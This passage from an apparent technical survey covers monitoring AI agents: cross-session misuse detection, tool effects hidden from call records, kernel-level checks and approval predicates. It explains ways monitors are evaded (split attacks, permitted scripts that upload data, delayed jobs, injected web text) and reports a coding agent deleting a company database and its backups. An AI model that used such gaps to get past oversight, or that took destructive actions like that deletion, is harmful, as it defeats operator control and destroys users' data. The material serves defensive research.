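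The table gives results for that part with the open model Gemma 4 26B as the monitor. The false-alarm rate is at most 10% in both columns. The harm window runs from the agent's first harmful commitment to the call that carries out the goal.

| What the monitor judges | Harmful runs flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| All requests so far, taken together | 95.6% | 16.6% |
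| The agent's current action, given the whole conversation | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotations that a model selects from the conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Reading the history raised detection by 15 to 17 percentage points. But most of these monitors placed their first flag outside the window in more than half of the harmful runs, nearly always too early. Although an early flag still stops the attack, Pramod and colleagues found that many early flags fell on preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and an honest user might take the same steps. The window scores are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the alarm thresholds on the same data they used for scoring.

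They also built versions of the harmful conversations in which the agent refuses at the point where it would first have done harm. With most models, monitors that judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these. The researchers count these flags as false alarms because the agent did no harm, but an operator who wants to find hostile users might not.

### Linking sessions and accounts

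A monitor that starts afresh with each conversation cannot connect steps spread across several. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) therefore keep a buffer for each user with up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from all of that user's sessions. A language model reads the buffer and decides whether to block the user. The researchers report the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random harmful case higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. Scoring users instead of single requests raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller model trained for this purpose.

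A buffer of the most recent requests works less well than one that keeps the most suspicious, because harmless requests push the suspicious ones out. But even when the buffer kept the most suspicious requests, the false-alarm rate rose considerably if only a small share of a user's requests were harmful.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, store what a user has obtained, whatever reason the user gave for wanting it. Experts first list the components of each known kind of attack. After each session j, a language model reads the assistant's outputs and produces a vector vⱼ with a 1 for every component that the session delivered. The user's inventory V is the bitwise "or" of these vectors:

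V = v₁ or v₂ or … or vₙ

The inventory records each component only the first time it appears. The monitor flags the user when the inventory contains a chosen fraction of the components of any listed attack. A reviewer can then see which components triggered the flag.

On 336 test cases, a monitor that judged each session separately found 44.6% of the attacks, while Magnet found 75.0%. A version that gave a language model the 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions found 72.0%. Magnet's reported F1 score implies that about 95% of its flags were correct, but the test set had roughly as many attacks as harmless cases. That share would be much lower in real traffic, where attacks are rare.

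An inventory that never forgets can also turn against honest users. Suppose a component appears in 1% of harmless sessions, independently each time. After 200 sessions, the chance that a harmless user has it is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

A professional who uses the assistant every day could gradually collect most of the components on a list. The operator can make old components expire, but a patient attacker can then wait until they do. Experts write the lists in advance, so Magnet cannot recognise an attack whose components nobody has listed. It detects combinations spread over time, but it only partly solves the problem of unlisted purposes.

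A user's history is no help when the steps come from several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, link conversations by their content instead:

1. A standard monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. The system turns the request and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and assigns it to a cluster of similar conversations.
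3. If the request is suspicious, or enough suspicious conversations have gathered in its cluster, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to refuse the request.

Most requests never reach the last step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

The researchers hid attacks on computer systems among ordinary conversations and counted an attack as detected if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, their monitor detected 65.8% of attacks and wrongly refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. The best standard monitor detected 55% at the same false-alarm rate. When the ratio was ten to one, their monitor detected between 81.1% and 87.2% of attacks, with false alarms in 2.35% to 3.09% of harmless conversations, while the standard monitor detected 75.0%, with false alarms in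 2.72%.

Despite the gain, there are still many false alarms. At a rate of 1.47%, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly interrupt 14,700 of them. An operator might accept having another model review that many extra conversations, but probably wouldn't accept that many refusals.

### Whose history the monitor keeps

Magnet and the user-level buffer both depend on tracing all of an attacker's actions to one user. An attacker who opens a second account starts with an empty history. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through payment methods, devices, login tokens or internet addresses, but they have not tested any of these. Such links can also join the accounts of unrelated users. If 50 colleagues share an office internet address, a monitor that links accounts by address would combine their harmless work into one inventory.

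An operator can link conversations by content without knowing who anyone is, but one customer's treatment then depends on other people's conversations. A security engineer whose ordinary work resembles an attack may be grouped with the attacker. The reviewing model also reads text from different customers side by side. At a consultancy that advises two banks, the monitor would then combine information that the consultants have to keep separate.

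Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a mechanism for surveilling users' interactions. In a workplace, the monitor's records also show what each employee asked for and who approved it. Millstone and colleagues recommend restricting who can access these records, limiting how long the operator keeps them, telling workers about them, and not using them in employment decisions.

Keeping records for less time protects privacy but limits what the monitor can detect. If the operator deletes all records after 30 days, the monitor cannot connect a step from January with one from March. Magnet needs less stored text than the other systems because the operator could delete the conversations and keep only the inventory. But an inventory that marks someone as having collected four of the five components of an attack is sensitive too, and without the conversations that person would find it hard to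 show that the work was innocent.

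## Effects that never appear in the tool-call record

A monitor that keeps every tool call can still miss some harms, because a run includes effects that no call describes. Suppose the office assistant proposes `run_shell` with the command `./tidy.sh`, a script that a colleague wrote to delete temporary files. If someone has since added a line that uploads the shared folder to a website, the command in the trace is still `./tidy.sh`.

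A monitor that checked every such effect would have what security engineers call complete mediation. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), made it a design principle to check every access to every object for authority. For agents, a monitor has complete mediation over a class of effects, such as "company data leaves the office network", if in every run each effect in the class happens only after the monitor has examined and allowed it.

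Neither approving `./tidy.sh` nor logging the upload afterwards counts as examining the upload. The course notes *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* quote the 1975 paper's warning that even in systems designed for security, flaws "provide paths that circumvent the intended access constraints".

A tool-call monitor can miss effects that no recorded call describes unless every action must pass through it, a property called complete mediation. Effects go unrecorded in four ways, none of which requires an attacker.

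| How the effect escapes | Office example | What the trace contains |
|---|---|---|
| The tool has undisclosed effects | A tool that converts invoices to text also uploads them to its developer | A call to convert an invoice |
| A permitted command starts other programs | `tidy.sh` runs a program that uploads the shared folder | The command `./tidy.sh` |
| The effect comes later | A scheduled job emails the sales file every Monday, and in March a colleague adds salaries to the file | The call that created the job |
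| Another system or a person reacts | The assistant marks an invoice as approved, and the accounting system pays it overnight | A change to one invoice |

### Tools with undisclosed effects

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a program called a server offer tools to any compatible agent. The model receives each tool's name, arguments and description, but not its code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that MCP has no built-in check that the description matches the code.

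They write a tool as T = (D, C), where D is everything the model can read about the tool and C is its code. Φ stands for the tool's function and Ψ for the set of its effects on the environment. The tool has a description-code inconsistency if

Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim.

In words, the tool either performs a different function from the one described or has at least one effect that the description omits. A description can include an effect the tool never has without violating the condition on effects.

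Shi and colleagues collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. Their detector found an inconsistency in 1,907 of the tools (9.93%), and 775 servers (35.0%) had at least one such tool. The detector could not check the 2,170 tools that had no description, so the share among the remaining 17,030 was 11.2%. Of the 775 servers, 183 account for 60% of the inconsistent tools.

Undeclared side effects made up 24.8% of the inconsistencies, or about 473 tools. In the other 75.2%, the function itself didn't match the description, most often because the code lacks a described feature. More than 473 tools probably have hidden effects, because the researchers counted each tool only under its main fault.

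One real tool is described as converting a local PDF file to formatted text, but its code uploads the file to an outside service. If the office assistant used it on an invoice, the trace would show only a conversion, so a rule against sending invoices outside the company would not block the call. Another tool submits orders to the MAX exchange. According to its description, the user must approve each order first, but the code submits the order immediately. An operator who believed the description might think the monitor didn't need an approval rule.

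The detector, DCIChecker, gathers a tool's main function and the helper functions it calls, up to three levels deep. It then asks a language model whether the code and description are consistent, and separately whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, it asks the model to weigh the reasons for each. In a test on 400 tools that the researchers labelled by hand, the results depended heavily on the wording of the question. When asked only about consistency, the model found 47.2% of the inconsistent tools. When asked only about inconsistency, it found all of them, but about 21% of its flags were wrong. With the full procedure, 96.0% of the flags were correct (precision), and the detector found 97.5% of the inconsistent tools (recall).

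The recall figure probably doesn't hold for the whole collection. Half of the 400 tools came from those the detector had flagged, whereas it flagged only 11.2% of all the tools it checked. Of the 200 unflagged tools in the sample, 5 were inconsistent. If the same 2.5% applies to all 15,123 unflagged tools, the detector missed about 378 inconsistent tools and correctly flagged about 1,831, so

recall ≈ 1,831 / (1,831 + 378) ≈ 83%.

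By this estimate, about 13% of the tools checked would be inconsistent, but the estimate is rough because it is based on only five errors.

### Labels that a server gives its own tools

MCP also lets a server label how a tool behaves. These labels, called annotations, can mark a tool as read-only, for example, or as safe to call twice with the same arguments. A monitor could use the read-only label as a predicate and allow every call to a tool with that label without asking the user.

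Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification requires clients to treat such labels, called annotations, as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. In a blog post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project explains that a server can declare a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. The post recommends network controls or sandboxing where an operator needs a guarantee. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification had already described tools as arbitrary code execution.

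Trusting the server doesn't fully solve the problem, because an honest developer can change the code and forget to update the description. According to the project's blog, most clients trust a server simply because the user chose to install it. Many servers provide no annotations, in which case the protocol assumes that the tool may change or destroy data and reach outside systems. This default is cautious, but it doesn't help a monitor tell a calculator from a tool that deletes files.

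The specification also advises clients to show users a tool's inputs before the call. This would not reveal the PDF converter's hidden upload, because the converter's only input is a file location.

### Analysing a tool's code before use

No checker can decide what every possible program will do, but many tools are simple enough for a partial analysis to help. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called `write_file` that saves text to a file and also sends the text's size to a metrics service. The tool's description mentions only the saving. The researchers added the hidden reporting to a real tool to imitate a recent leak in other agent software.

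Their method combines analysis of the code with a sandbox around each effect:

1. An analyser follows the code from the tool's entry point and lists every kind of effect it can reach. For `write_file`, the list contains a file write and a network write.
2. The client compares the list with the user's policy. If the policy forbids network writes while the agent handles sensitive data, the client rejects the call.
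3. The analyser can't know which file a future call will name, so the tool's developer wraps the file write in a small sandbox. The client sends the permitted folders with each call, and the sandbox refuses to write anywhere else.
4. The analyser confirms that the code performs no effect outside a sandbox and never alters the limits that the client sent.

The server might also run different code from the code someone analysed. Adam and colleagues propose remote attestation, in which special hardware certifies which program a distant machine is running.

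The researchers replayed recorded sessions for three situations, each with a harmless and a harmful version. A single sandbox with fixed rules around the whole server handled three of the six versions correctly, no better than having no protection. The code analysis alone handled five, and the combination handled all six. This shows that the design can work, but not how often it would fail in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the situations and gave the system a correct policy for each one. The analyser also works only on tools written in Rust, and it can't follow an effect into a shell command, database or web service.

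Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, measured how much each kind of evidence about a tool contributes. They tested 8 benign tools and 8 malicious variants whose descriptions gave no hint of the added behaviour. They applied written rules to the evidence in stages, and each row of the table adds one kind of evidence to those above it.

| Evidence added | Malicious tools rejected | Benign tools rejected |
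|---|---|---|
| Description | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| The program's requests to the operating system during a trial run | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Effects in a trial run with imitation outside services | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Source code | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

With only tool descriptions to go on, the rules rejected as many benign tools as malicious ones. Trial runs removed the false rejections, but a trial run reveals only the behaviour that its inputs trigger. If a tool uploads data only on the last day of the month, a test on the 10th will miss the upload. Source code can reveal that condition, and here it exposed one more malicious tool.

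The source code also led the rules to reject two benign tools. One controls a computer's terminal, and its code can run other programs and capture the screen. A malicious tool might contain the same functions, but a terminal controller needs powerful functions to do its job. In the rows with trial runs, the rules also did not admit any benign tool without restrictions. With only 16 tools, one different verdict changes a rate by 12.5 percentage points, so the pattern is more useful than the exact figures.

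Reviewing a tool's code is worthwhile before installing it if it will handle sensitive data. But a reviewer can't tell from the code what `run_shell` will do, because the agent chooses the program after the review. MCP also allows a server to change its list of tools later.

### Checks inside the operating system

A monitor can also check effects in the kernel, the core of the operating system. On an ordinary computer, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, to open a file, start another program or connect to the internet. A check in the kernel therefore applies to the programs that `tidy.sh` starts as well as to the script itself.

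Engineers were monitoring system calls long before language-model agents existed. In 2003, Tal Garfinkel described common mistakes in tools that confine a program by checking its system calls. Such a tool could check the obvious way to reach a resource and miss an indirect one. A file name could also refer to a harmless file when the tool checked it and to a different file when the kernel opened it. Moving a monitor closer to the effects therefore doesn't automatically give it complete mediation.

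Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, apply the approach to agents. Their system runs small programs inside the Linux kernel with a standard mechanism called eBPF. These programs attach labels to processes (running programs), files and network connections, and pass the labels on as data moves. If L(x) is the set of labels on x, the main steps are:

- when process p reads file f, L(p) becomes L(p) ∪ L(f);
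- when process p writes file f, L(f) becomes L(f) ∪ L(p);
- when process p starts process q, L(q) includes L(p).

Suppose the operator forbids sending data from `payroll.xlsx` over the network, and `tidy.sh` runs one program that copies the file and another that uploads the copy. The operator's rule labels `payroll.xlsx` as "payroll".

| Event in the kernel | What carries the label "payroll" afterwards |
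|---|---|
| The copying program reads `payroll.xlsx` | The file and the copying program |
| The copying program writes `old.tmp` | Also `old.tmp` |
| The uploading program reads `old.tmp` | Also the uploading program |
| The uploading program asks for a network connection | The same four, and the kernel refuses the connection |

A tool-call monitor could have checked only the command `./tidy.sh`. As in FORGE, the labels also block some harmless actions. For example, a program that has read the payroll can't connect to the network, even to fetch a weather forecast.

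ActPlane's rules can also depend on the order of events. One rule from a real software project stops the agent from committing code with Git unless the tests have passed since the last edit. This works like the "since" operator, but applies to the programs that actually ran. The agent may add such rules for itself, but it can't weaken the rules that the agent's operator loaded before it started.

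A rule can respond in three ways. "Block" refuses an operation before it happens, which closes the gap between check and use. "Kill" ends the program just after the operation, and "notify" only sends the agent a message. Only "block" meets the definition of complete mediation, although killing a program can prevent its next step.

Zheng and colleagues compared ActPlane with tool-call monitors using 38 rules from software projects' written instructions. They had a language model create five recorded runs for each rule. Two runs obeyed the rule and three broke it, one directly through a tool call, one through a script, and one through a file that looked harmless. The researchers replayed each run, then let the agent continue for up to five more steps. They counted a violation as resolved if the monitor intervened and the agent then complied.

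| Monitor | Violations resolved, of 114 | Compliant runs handled correctly, of 76 | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that judges each call | 44 | 48 | 48.4% |
| Text patterns applied to each call | 38 | 48 | 45.3% |
| FIDES, which tracks data flow between tool calls | 41 | 52 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 75 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 58 | 75.8% |

The first and last columns partly measure how the agent responded. Without explanations, ActPlane detected 75.4% of the violations, but the agent complied after fewer than a third of these detections. With explanations, ActPlane detected about the same share (77.2%), and the agent complied almost every time. The three tool-call monitors detected only 34% to 40% of the violations.

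ActPlane's lead came almost entirely from the indirect runs, which made up two thirds of the violations, while all the systems did about equally well on direct violations. An operator whose agents rarely use scripts would therefore gain less from ActPlane, and the test doesn't measure how often agents use them. ActPlane also wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 compliant runs. In 17 of them, the language model that translated the written instructions had made the rule too broad.

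The checks add little time. With 32 rules loaded, a replayed agent session took 1.9% longer and a large software build took 6.5% longer. With 100 rules, the added time stayed below 8.4%. These measurements cover only runs that broke no rules.

In another test, 361 workplace tasks tempted an agent to do something unsafe, and it did so in 106 of them without ActPlane. ActPlane stopped 78 of those 106 (74%), but it also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. Some of the 28 it didn't stop involved harmful chat messages or text in files. ActPlane doesn't inspect file contents, so it can stop a program from changing `budget.xlsx` but can't tell whether a permitted change enters the wrong figure.

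A rule that names a program also misses other programs that do the same job. For example, a rule that forbids Git from making a commit doesn't match a different program that makes one. The kernel still handles that program's file writes and network connections, so the operator can write a rule about those instead. That rule is harder to write because many harmless programs write to the same files.

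### From an effect back to its purpose

Kernel events show what a program did, but not why. Whether the assistant pays the supplier or a thief, the kernel receives the same kinds of request to connect to the bank and send some encrypted data. The tool-call record has the account number and the user's request, which a monitor needs to tell the two payments apart. Replacing that record with kernel events would reveal effects the record omits, but the monitor would lose this information.

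Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, therefore collect both kinds of evidence. Their tool reads the agent's conversation with the language model just before encryption and just after decryption, and it records events from the kernel. It then looks for three signs that a particular model response led to a particular event:

- Process lineage: the agent's own process, or a process descended from it, caused the event.
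- Timing: the event came within a short window after the response, typically 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- Matching arguments: a file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the event.

A second language model reads the combined record and judges whether the events fit the agent's task. In one test, the user asked an agent to build a program, and hidden text on a web page led the agent to read a system file and send it to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and the second model found that the actions didn't fit the task. Across three programming jobs, AgentSight added 2.9% to the running time on average. The paper gives examples of successful detection but no error rates.

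These signs work poorly for delayed effects. Suppose the agent writes a script on Monday and schedules it for Friday. The operating system's scheduler starts the script, so the new process doesn't descend from the agent, and the delay is far longer than 500 milliseconds. A matching file name would be the only remaining clue, but AgentSight discards events from outside the agent's family of processes before it compares names.

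Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, solve this by keeping the connection on the file itself:

1. When the agent sends the model a new prompt, the kernel gives that interaction a number.
2. The number passes to the processes that the agent starts, and to any file they write.
3. On Friday, the scheduler opens the file and receives the number from it.
4. The script and its network connections receive the number in turn, so an investigator can trace them back to Monday's prompt.

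In one of the researchers' tests, an hourly job gave an outsider control of the computer, and AgentLoupe traced the job back to the request that had created it. In another, the agent wrote a command into a file that agents read when they start. In a later session, an agent read the file and ran the command when the user made an ordinary request. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file.

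If labels spread forever, they would eventually connect almost every event on a long-running computer to every other. AgentLoupe therefore starts a new number with each independent prompt and keeps a reference to the old one. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often it still makes false connections or misses real ones. AgentLoupe increased running time by 4.5% to 8.0% in three tasks.

AgentSight and AgentLoupe record effects without blocking them, so neither provides complete mediation. They are more useful after an incident, when an operator needs to find the cause and look for other jobs or files left over from the same conversation.

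To prevent delayed harm, the operator can treat scheduling a job as a consequential effect and require approval for it. But the job's effect may change after approval. The Monday email was harmless until a colleague added salaries to the file, so the monitor has to check the file each week before the email is sent. Stored memory needs a similar check. Adam and colleagues note that when an agent follows a stored instruction, it may be hard to tell whose authority the instruction carries. They suggest recording the instruction's origin when the agent saves it, so that a later session doesn't mistake an outsider's text for the user's request.

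### When another system or person acts

The accounting system in the first table pays an approved invoice overnight. The payment happens on a different computer, so a monitor in the kernel of the assistant's computer can record only the network connection that carried the approval. The same limit applies to an MCP tool that runs on its developer's server.

In some of ActPlane's 28 failures on the workplace tasks, the agent uploaded a file to another service or changed a database inside one. The rules covered the right type of harm, but the agent caused it by a route that ActPlane's kernel checks did not observe. Zheng and colleagues conclude that catching these effects would require checks that can interpret the services' protocols.

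Blocking all contact with a service would often stop legitimate work. Adam and colleagues' prototype can allow or forbid a whole web domain, but reading a post and publishing one may use the same domain. They suggest that web services could publish descriptions of what each request does or enforce the user's policy themselves. Either option works only if another company cooperates and what it provides is accurate.

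If the company also controls the accounting system, it could require the monitor's approval before each payment, which would restore complete mediation for payments that start there. Failing that, it could have the accounting system report each payment to the monitor afterward. That would be too late to stop the payment, but the monitor could count the amount toward the daily limit and block the next approval if it would exceed the limit.

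No program can intercept the next step when that step is a person's decision. If the assistant emails the staff that the office is closed tomorrow, forty people may stay at home, but the trace contains only one permitted email. The operator's last chance to prevent the harm is to check whether the email is true before the assistant sends it.

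## Predicates and the facts they stand for

A monitor that intercepts every effect can still allow a harmful one, because the predicates it evaluates may not match the facts the operator cares about. Let p be a predicate and F the fact it stands for. A run has an abstraction gap if p and F have different truth values when the call takes effect.

### What a rule needs from the world

Software engineers studied this problem long before AI agents existed. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses the example of a turnstile at a zoo entrance. Its software receives a signal when a visitor inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. The zoo requires that entries never exceed payments. But the software receives no signal when someone enters, so its specification can mention only coins, pushes and locks. Software that meets the specification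 also meets the requirement, because visitors have to push the barrier to enter and can't push it while it is locked. If a visitor climbs over, the software still meets its specification, but the zoo has an unpaid entry.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the relationship as

E, S ⊢ R.

E, S ⊢ R means that the requirement R follows logically from the assumptions E and the specification S. R is a condition on the world, S is a condition on events at the boundary between the machine and the world, and E describes how the world is assumed to behave. Zave calls *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997), which she wrote with Jackson, the mature version of this framework. Jackson says a specification can take the form "whenever c is true do not permit e to occur", where c depends only on past events at the boundary. Rules for tool-call monitors have the same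 form.

For the rule "no deletion without approval", the requirement R could be that the assistant deletes a record only if the record's owner has knowingly agreed. The specification S is that the host never runs a call labelled destructive(a) unless the trace already contains approved(a). S leads to R only with assumptions like these:

| | Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant can delete records only through calls that the monitor checks | A script deletes them |
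| 2 | Labelling marks every call that deletes a record as destructive | A tool named `trim_history` matches no keyword |
| 3 | approved(a) becomes true only when a person agrees | The agent calls a "confirm" tool itself |
| 4 | That person owns the record | A colleague agrees instead |
| 5 | The person understands what the deletion will do | The person clicks without reading |
| 6 | The approval and the call refer to the same record | The person meant a different draft |
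| 7 | The agreement still applies when the tool runs | The owner has since added new data |
| 8 | The tool deletes the named record and nothing else | It also deletes the backup |

Suppose the assistant deletes a record x. By assumptions 1 and 2, the monitor checked the call and treated it as destructive, and by assumption 8 the call named x. By S, the trace already contained approved(x). Assumptions 3 to 6 imply that the owner knowingly agreed to delete x, and assumption 7 implies that the agreement still applied. If any assumption fails, the owner can lose a record even when the monitor works perfectly.

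Whether a wrong predicate causes a miss or a false alarm depends on its place in the rule.

| Predicate | True although the fact is false | False although the fact is true |
|---|---|---|
| destructive(a), which triggers the rule | False alarm | Miss |
| approved(a), which satisfies the rule | Miss | False alarm |

An operator who worries mostly about misses should therefore define "destructive" broadly and "approved" narrowly.

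### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

Kekatos and colleagues made both kinds of error in their keyword labelling. Their approval keywords originally included "ack", meant for tools that acknowledge a request. But "slack" contains "ack", so `invite_user_to_slack` and `remove_user_from_slack` counted as approvals. The agents made 595 such calls in AgentDojo's tasks for Slack, a workplace chat service, and each call suppressed every later flag in its run. Correcting the keyword raised the detection rate from 40.3% to 63.9% on these tasks and from 61.6% to 70.2% across all tasks, while the false-alarm rate barely changed.

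The other error was treating look-ups of past transactions as payments. Correcting it lowered the false-alarm rate from 32.5% to 29.3% and left detection almost unchanged, at 70.1%. The results of both corrections match the table above, with the overly broad approval label having caused misses and the overly broad payment label having caused false alarms.

To check the keyword labels, the researchers labelled 54 tool names by hand, without knowing how the labels would affect detection, and compared the two sets.

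| Class of action | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Missing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Disabling a protection | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Payment | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Sending data out | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Changing a device or setting | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 27 | 3 | 5 |

Precision was 27/30 = 0.90, and recall was 27/32 = 0.84. Recall was lowest for tools that send data out. The keywords missed two of these six tools, so a rule against leaks can never fire on those two.

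The keywords gave 47 of the 54 tools the right main class (87.0%). But 20 of the tools are read-only look-ups, which are easy to exclude by their prefixes. If the keywords got all 20 right, they were right on 27 of the other 34, or about 79%. The precision of 0.90 may also be slightly too high. It was 0.84 on these same names before the researchers stopped counting look-ups as actions, and they did not test the corrected keywords on new names.

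They then replayed the recorded runs with other labellings. One used the hand labels wherever they existed. A more conservative one removed every risky label from any tool that matched more than one class.

| Labelling | AgentDojo detection rate | AgentDojo false-alarm rate | STAC detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 70.1% | 29.3% | 71.8% |
| Keywords corrected by hand | 79.9% | 43.9% | 73.1% |
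| Conservative | 69.0% | 26.0% | 61.7% |

A fourth labelling, which added the missing labels but removed none, gave the same results as the hand-corrected one.

With more accurate action labels, the rules caught about 10 percentage points more of the AgentDojo attacks, but false alarms rose by nearly 15 points. With the keywords, the rules fired 2.4 times as often on successful attacks as on harmless runs, and this ratio fell to 1.8 with the corrected labels. Because the AgentDojo runs contain no approvals, the rules flag each newly recognised action whether or not the user wanted it. Better labels help only if the trace also shows which actions the user approved.

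### What written policies refer to

Operators also have to turn written instructions into predicates. Zheng and colleagues, who built ActPlane, studied how hard this is in 64 popular software projects that give coding agents written instructions. They used language models to split the instruction files into 2,116 statements and sort them, and people checked a sample of 100. About 64% of the statements (1,361) were policies that require, forbid or restrict something the agent does. The rest were descriptions, such as which programming language the project uses.

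| What a check must examine | Share of the 1,361 policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, communication or style | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |
| The contents of a file | 38% | Prefer one programming keyword to another |
| A single event | 29% | Never push changes directly to the main branch |
| Several events | 16% | Run the full test suite before committing code |

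Zheng and colleagues call the last three groups, which contain 1,127 policies, system-observable because a program could in principle check these policies from files and events. Only about one policy in six concerns several events, but 81% of the projects have at least one such policy.

Most system-observable policies (73.6%) do not specify the predicate that a monitor would need. Of all system-observable policies, 64.2% need project context. For example, "the full test suite" means different commands in different projects, so someone has to look up the right one. Another 9.4% need task context. For example, "do not update dependencies without approval" depends on what the user has allowed in the current session. The remaining 26.4% name every command, path and pattern.

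Of the policies about several events, 95% need such context, compared with 58% of those about file contents. The rules that rely most on a monitor's memory are therefore the hardest to copy from one project to another. The survey covers only software projects, mostly ones that build AI agents, so these percentages could be quite different for an office or a clinic.

Someone has to supply the missing context, and the agent can often do this most easily because it has already read the project's files. But an agent that decides which command counts as "the tests" can choose one that checks very little. A person can review that choice once, before the monitor starts using it, which takes much less work than reviewing every commit.

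### Facts that change after the check

A predicate that is correct when the monitor evaluates it can be wrong by the time the tool runs. Suppose the owner approves deleting an old draft at 10:00, a colleague adds new figures to it at 10:05, and the assistant deletes it at 10:10. The owner did approve the deletion, but only of the version without the new figures.

Rules with time limits reduce this risk. Kekatos and colleagues tested one that allows an export only within 24 hours of consent. On their hand-written log, with consent given at hour 0, the monitor allowed an export at hour 12 but not one at hour 48. After a new consent at hour 50, it allowed an export at hour 60. If an owner changes her mind an hour after consenting, the monitor will still allow exports for the other 23 hours unless the withdrawal also enters the trace. The rule also blocks an export 48 hours after consent even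 if the owner still agrees.

For files, the operator can do better by comparing versions. If the approval is for version 7 of the draft, the deletion tool does not run when the current version is 8. The storage system has to compare the versions and delete the file in one indivisible step. If the monitor compares the versions and then releases the call, a colleague can still save a change before the deletion.

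Old facts can also cause harm much later in a run. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) describes a stale memory record at step 3 that causes a failure at step 18. The paper proposes that traces record how fresh each retrieved memory was. A monitor could then require a new look-up before any irreversible action that relies on an old memory.

Sometimes the call itself makes the fact being checked false. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a storage volume that held the live database of the company PocketOS. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, published by the cloud provider Railway, shows the command, which was a single web request with an access token and the identifier of one volume. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026), the backups were on the same volume.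 A rule that allowed deletion only when backed_up(x) was true would have allowed this call, because the backups existed until the call deleted them. The predicate has to mean "a copy will remain after this call". Railway restored the data, and Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that it extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours.

### When a click counts as consent

A monitor can record with near certainty that someone clicked "Approve", but it is much harder to establish that they gave informed consent. Jackson advises engineers to write descriptions using terms whose instances people can recognise reliably. "Flight" is a poor choice for an airline system because it is unclear whether a cancelled flight counts. "Approved" has the same problem. A more reliable predicate is clicked(u, m, t), meaning that user u clicked "Approve" under message m at time t. Inferring consent from the click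 is then an explicit assumption that the operator can examine.

How much a click proves depends on how often people click when they should refuse. Take the 300 deletions from the shared folder, of which 30 are harmful. Suppose a busy manager approves 98% of the harmless requests and 80% of the harmful ones. About 265 harmless and 24 harmful deletions then go ahead. The harmful share falls only from 10% to

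24 / (265 + 24) ≈ 8.3%.

The trace contains a valid approval for each of the 289 deletions. The manager would do better with a message that lists the files and shows whether a backup exists, and probably with fewer requests to read.

An earlier instruction is weaker evidence of approval than a click, because the user gave it before knowing what the agent would propose. Steinder and Franke describe an agent that reads "clean up old records" as permission for bulk deletion, though the user may have meant only ten records. A labelling step that counts every request as an approval would make the same mistake.

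### Recordings in which nobody could approve

Kekatos and colleagues checked whether recorded runs contain any approvals by searching the tool names and then the users' messages. They compared the attack collections AgentDojo and STAC with τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks whose instructions require the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing any data.

| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
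|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded runs | 6,899 | 483 | 1,980 |
| Average number of user messages per run | 1.00 | 2.61 | 7.08 |
| Runs with an approval before the harmful step or data change | 0 | 3 (0.6%) | 1,039 (52.5%) |

The number of approvals found depends on the search method. In STAC, a search of tool names found approvals in 6 chains, a search of users' messages for clear permission found them in 39, and a looser search found them in 70. But the permission came before the harmful step in only 3 chains, where it could have affected a monitor's decision.

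An approval is a response to a proposed action, so the user must be able to reply after the agent proposes it. AgentDojo gives the user one message at the start, and the agent then works alone until it finishes, so there are no approvals to find, however good the search. STAC lets the user speak again, but its attacks work by reaching the harmful step without going back to the user.

In τ-bench, all 1,039 approvals followed an agent message with no tool call, so Kekatos and colleagues count them as confirmations of a proposal. The share ranged from 46.5% to 65.4% across two task types and two models, so no single group of runs explains it.

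Even in τ-bench, the search found fewer approvals than the policy requires. About 88.7% of runs (1,756) include a call that changes data, and at most 59% of those contain a recognised approval before the change. In the others, the agent may have broken the policy, or the customer may have agreed in words that the search did not recognise. A monitor that labels approvals the same way would block the change in both cases. The researchers could not measure detection on τ-bench because it contains no labelled attacks. They suggest combining its conversations with AgentDojo's attack labels.

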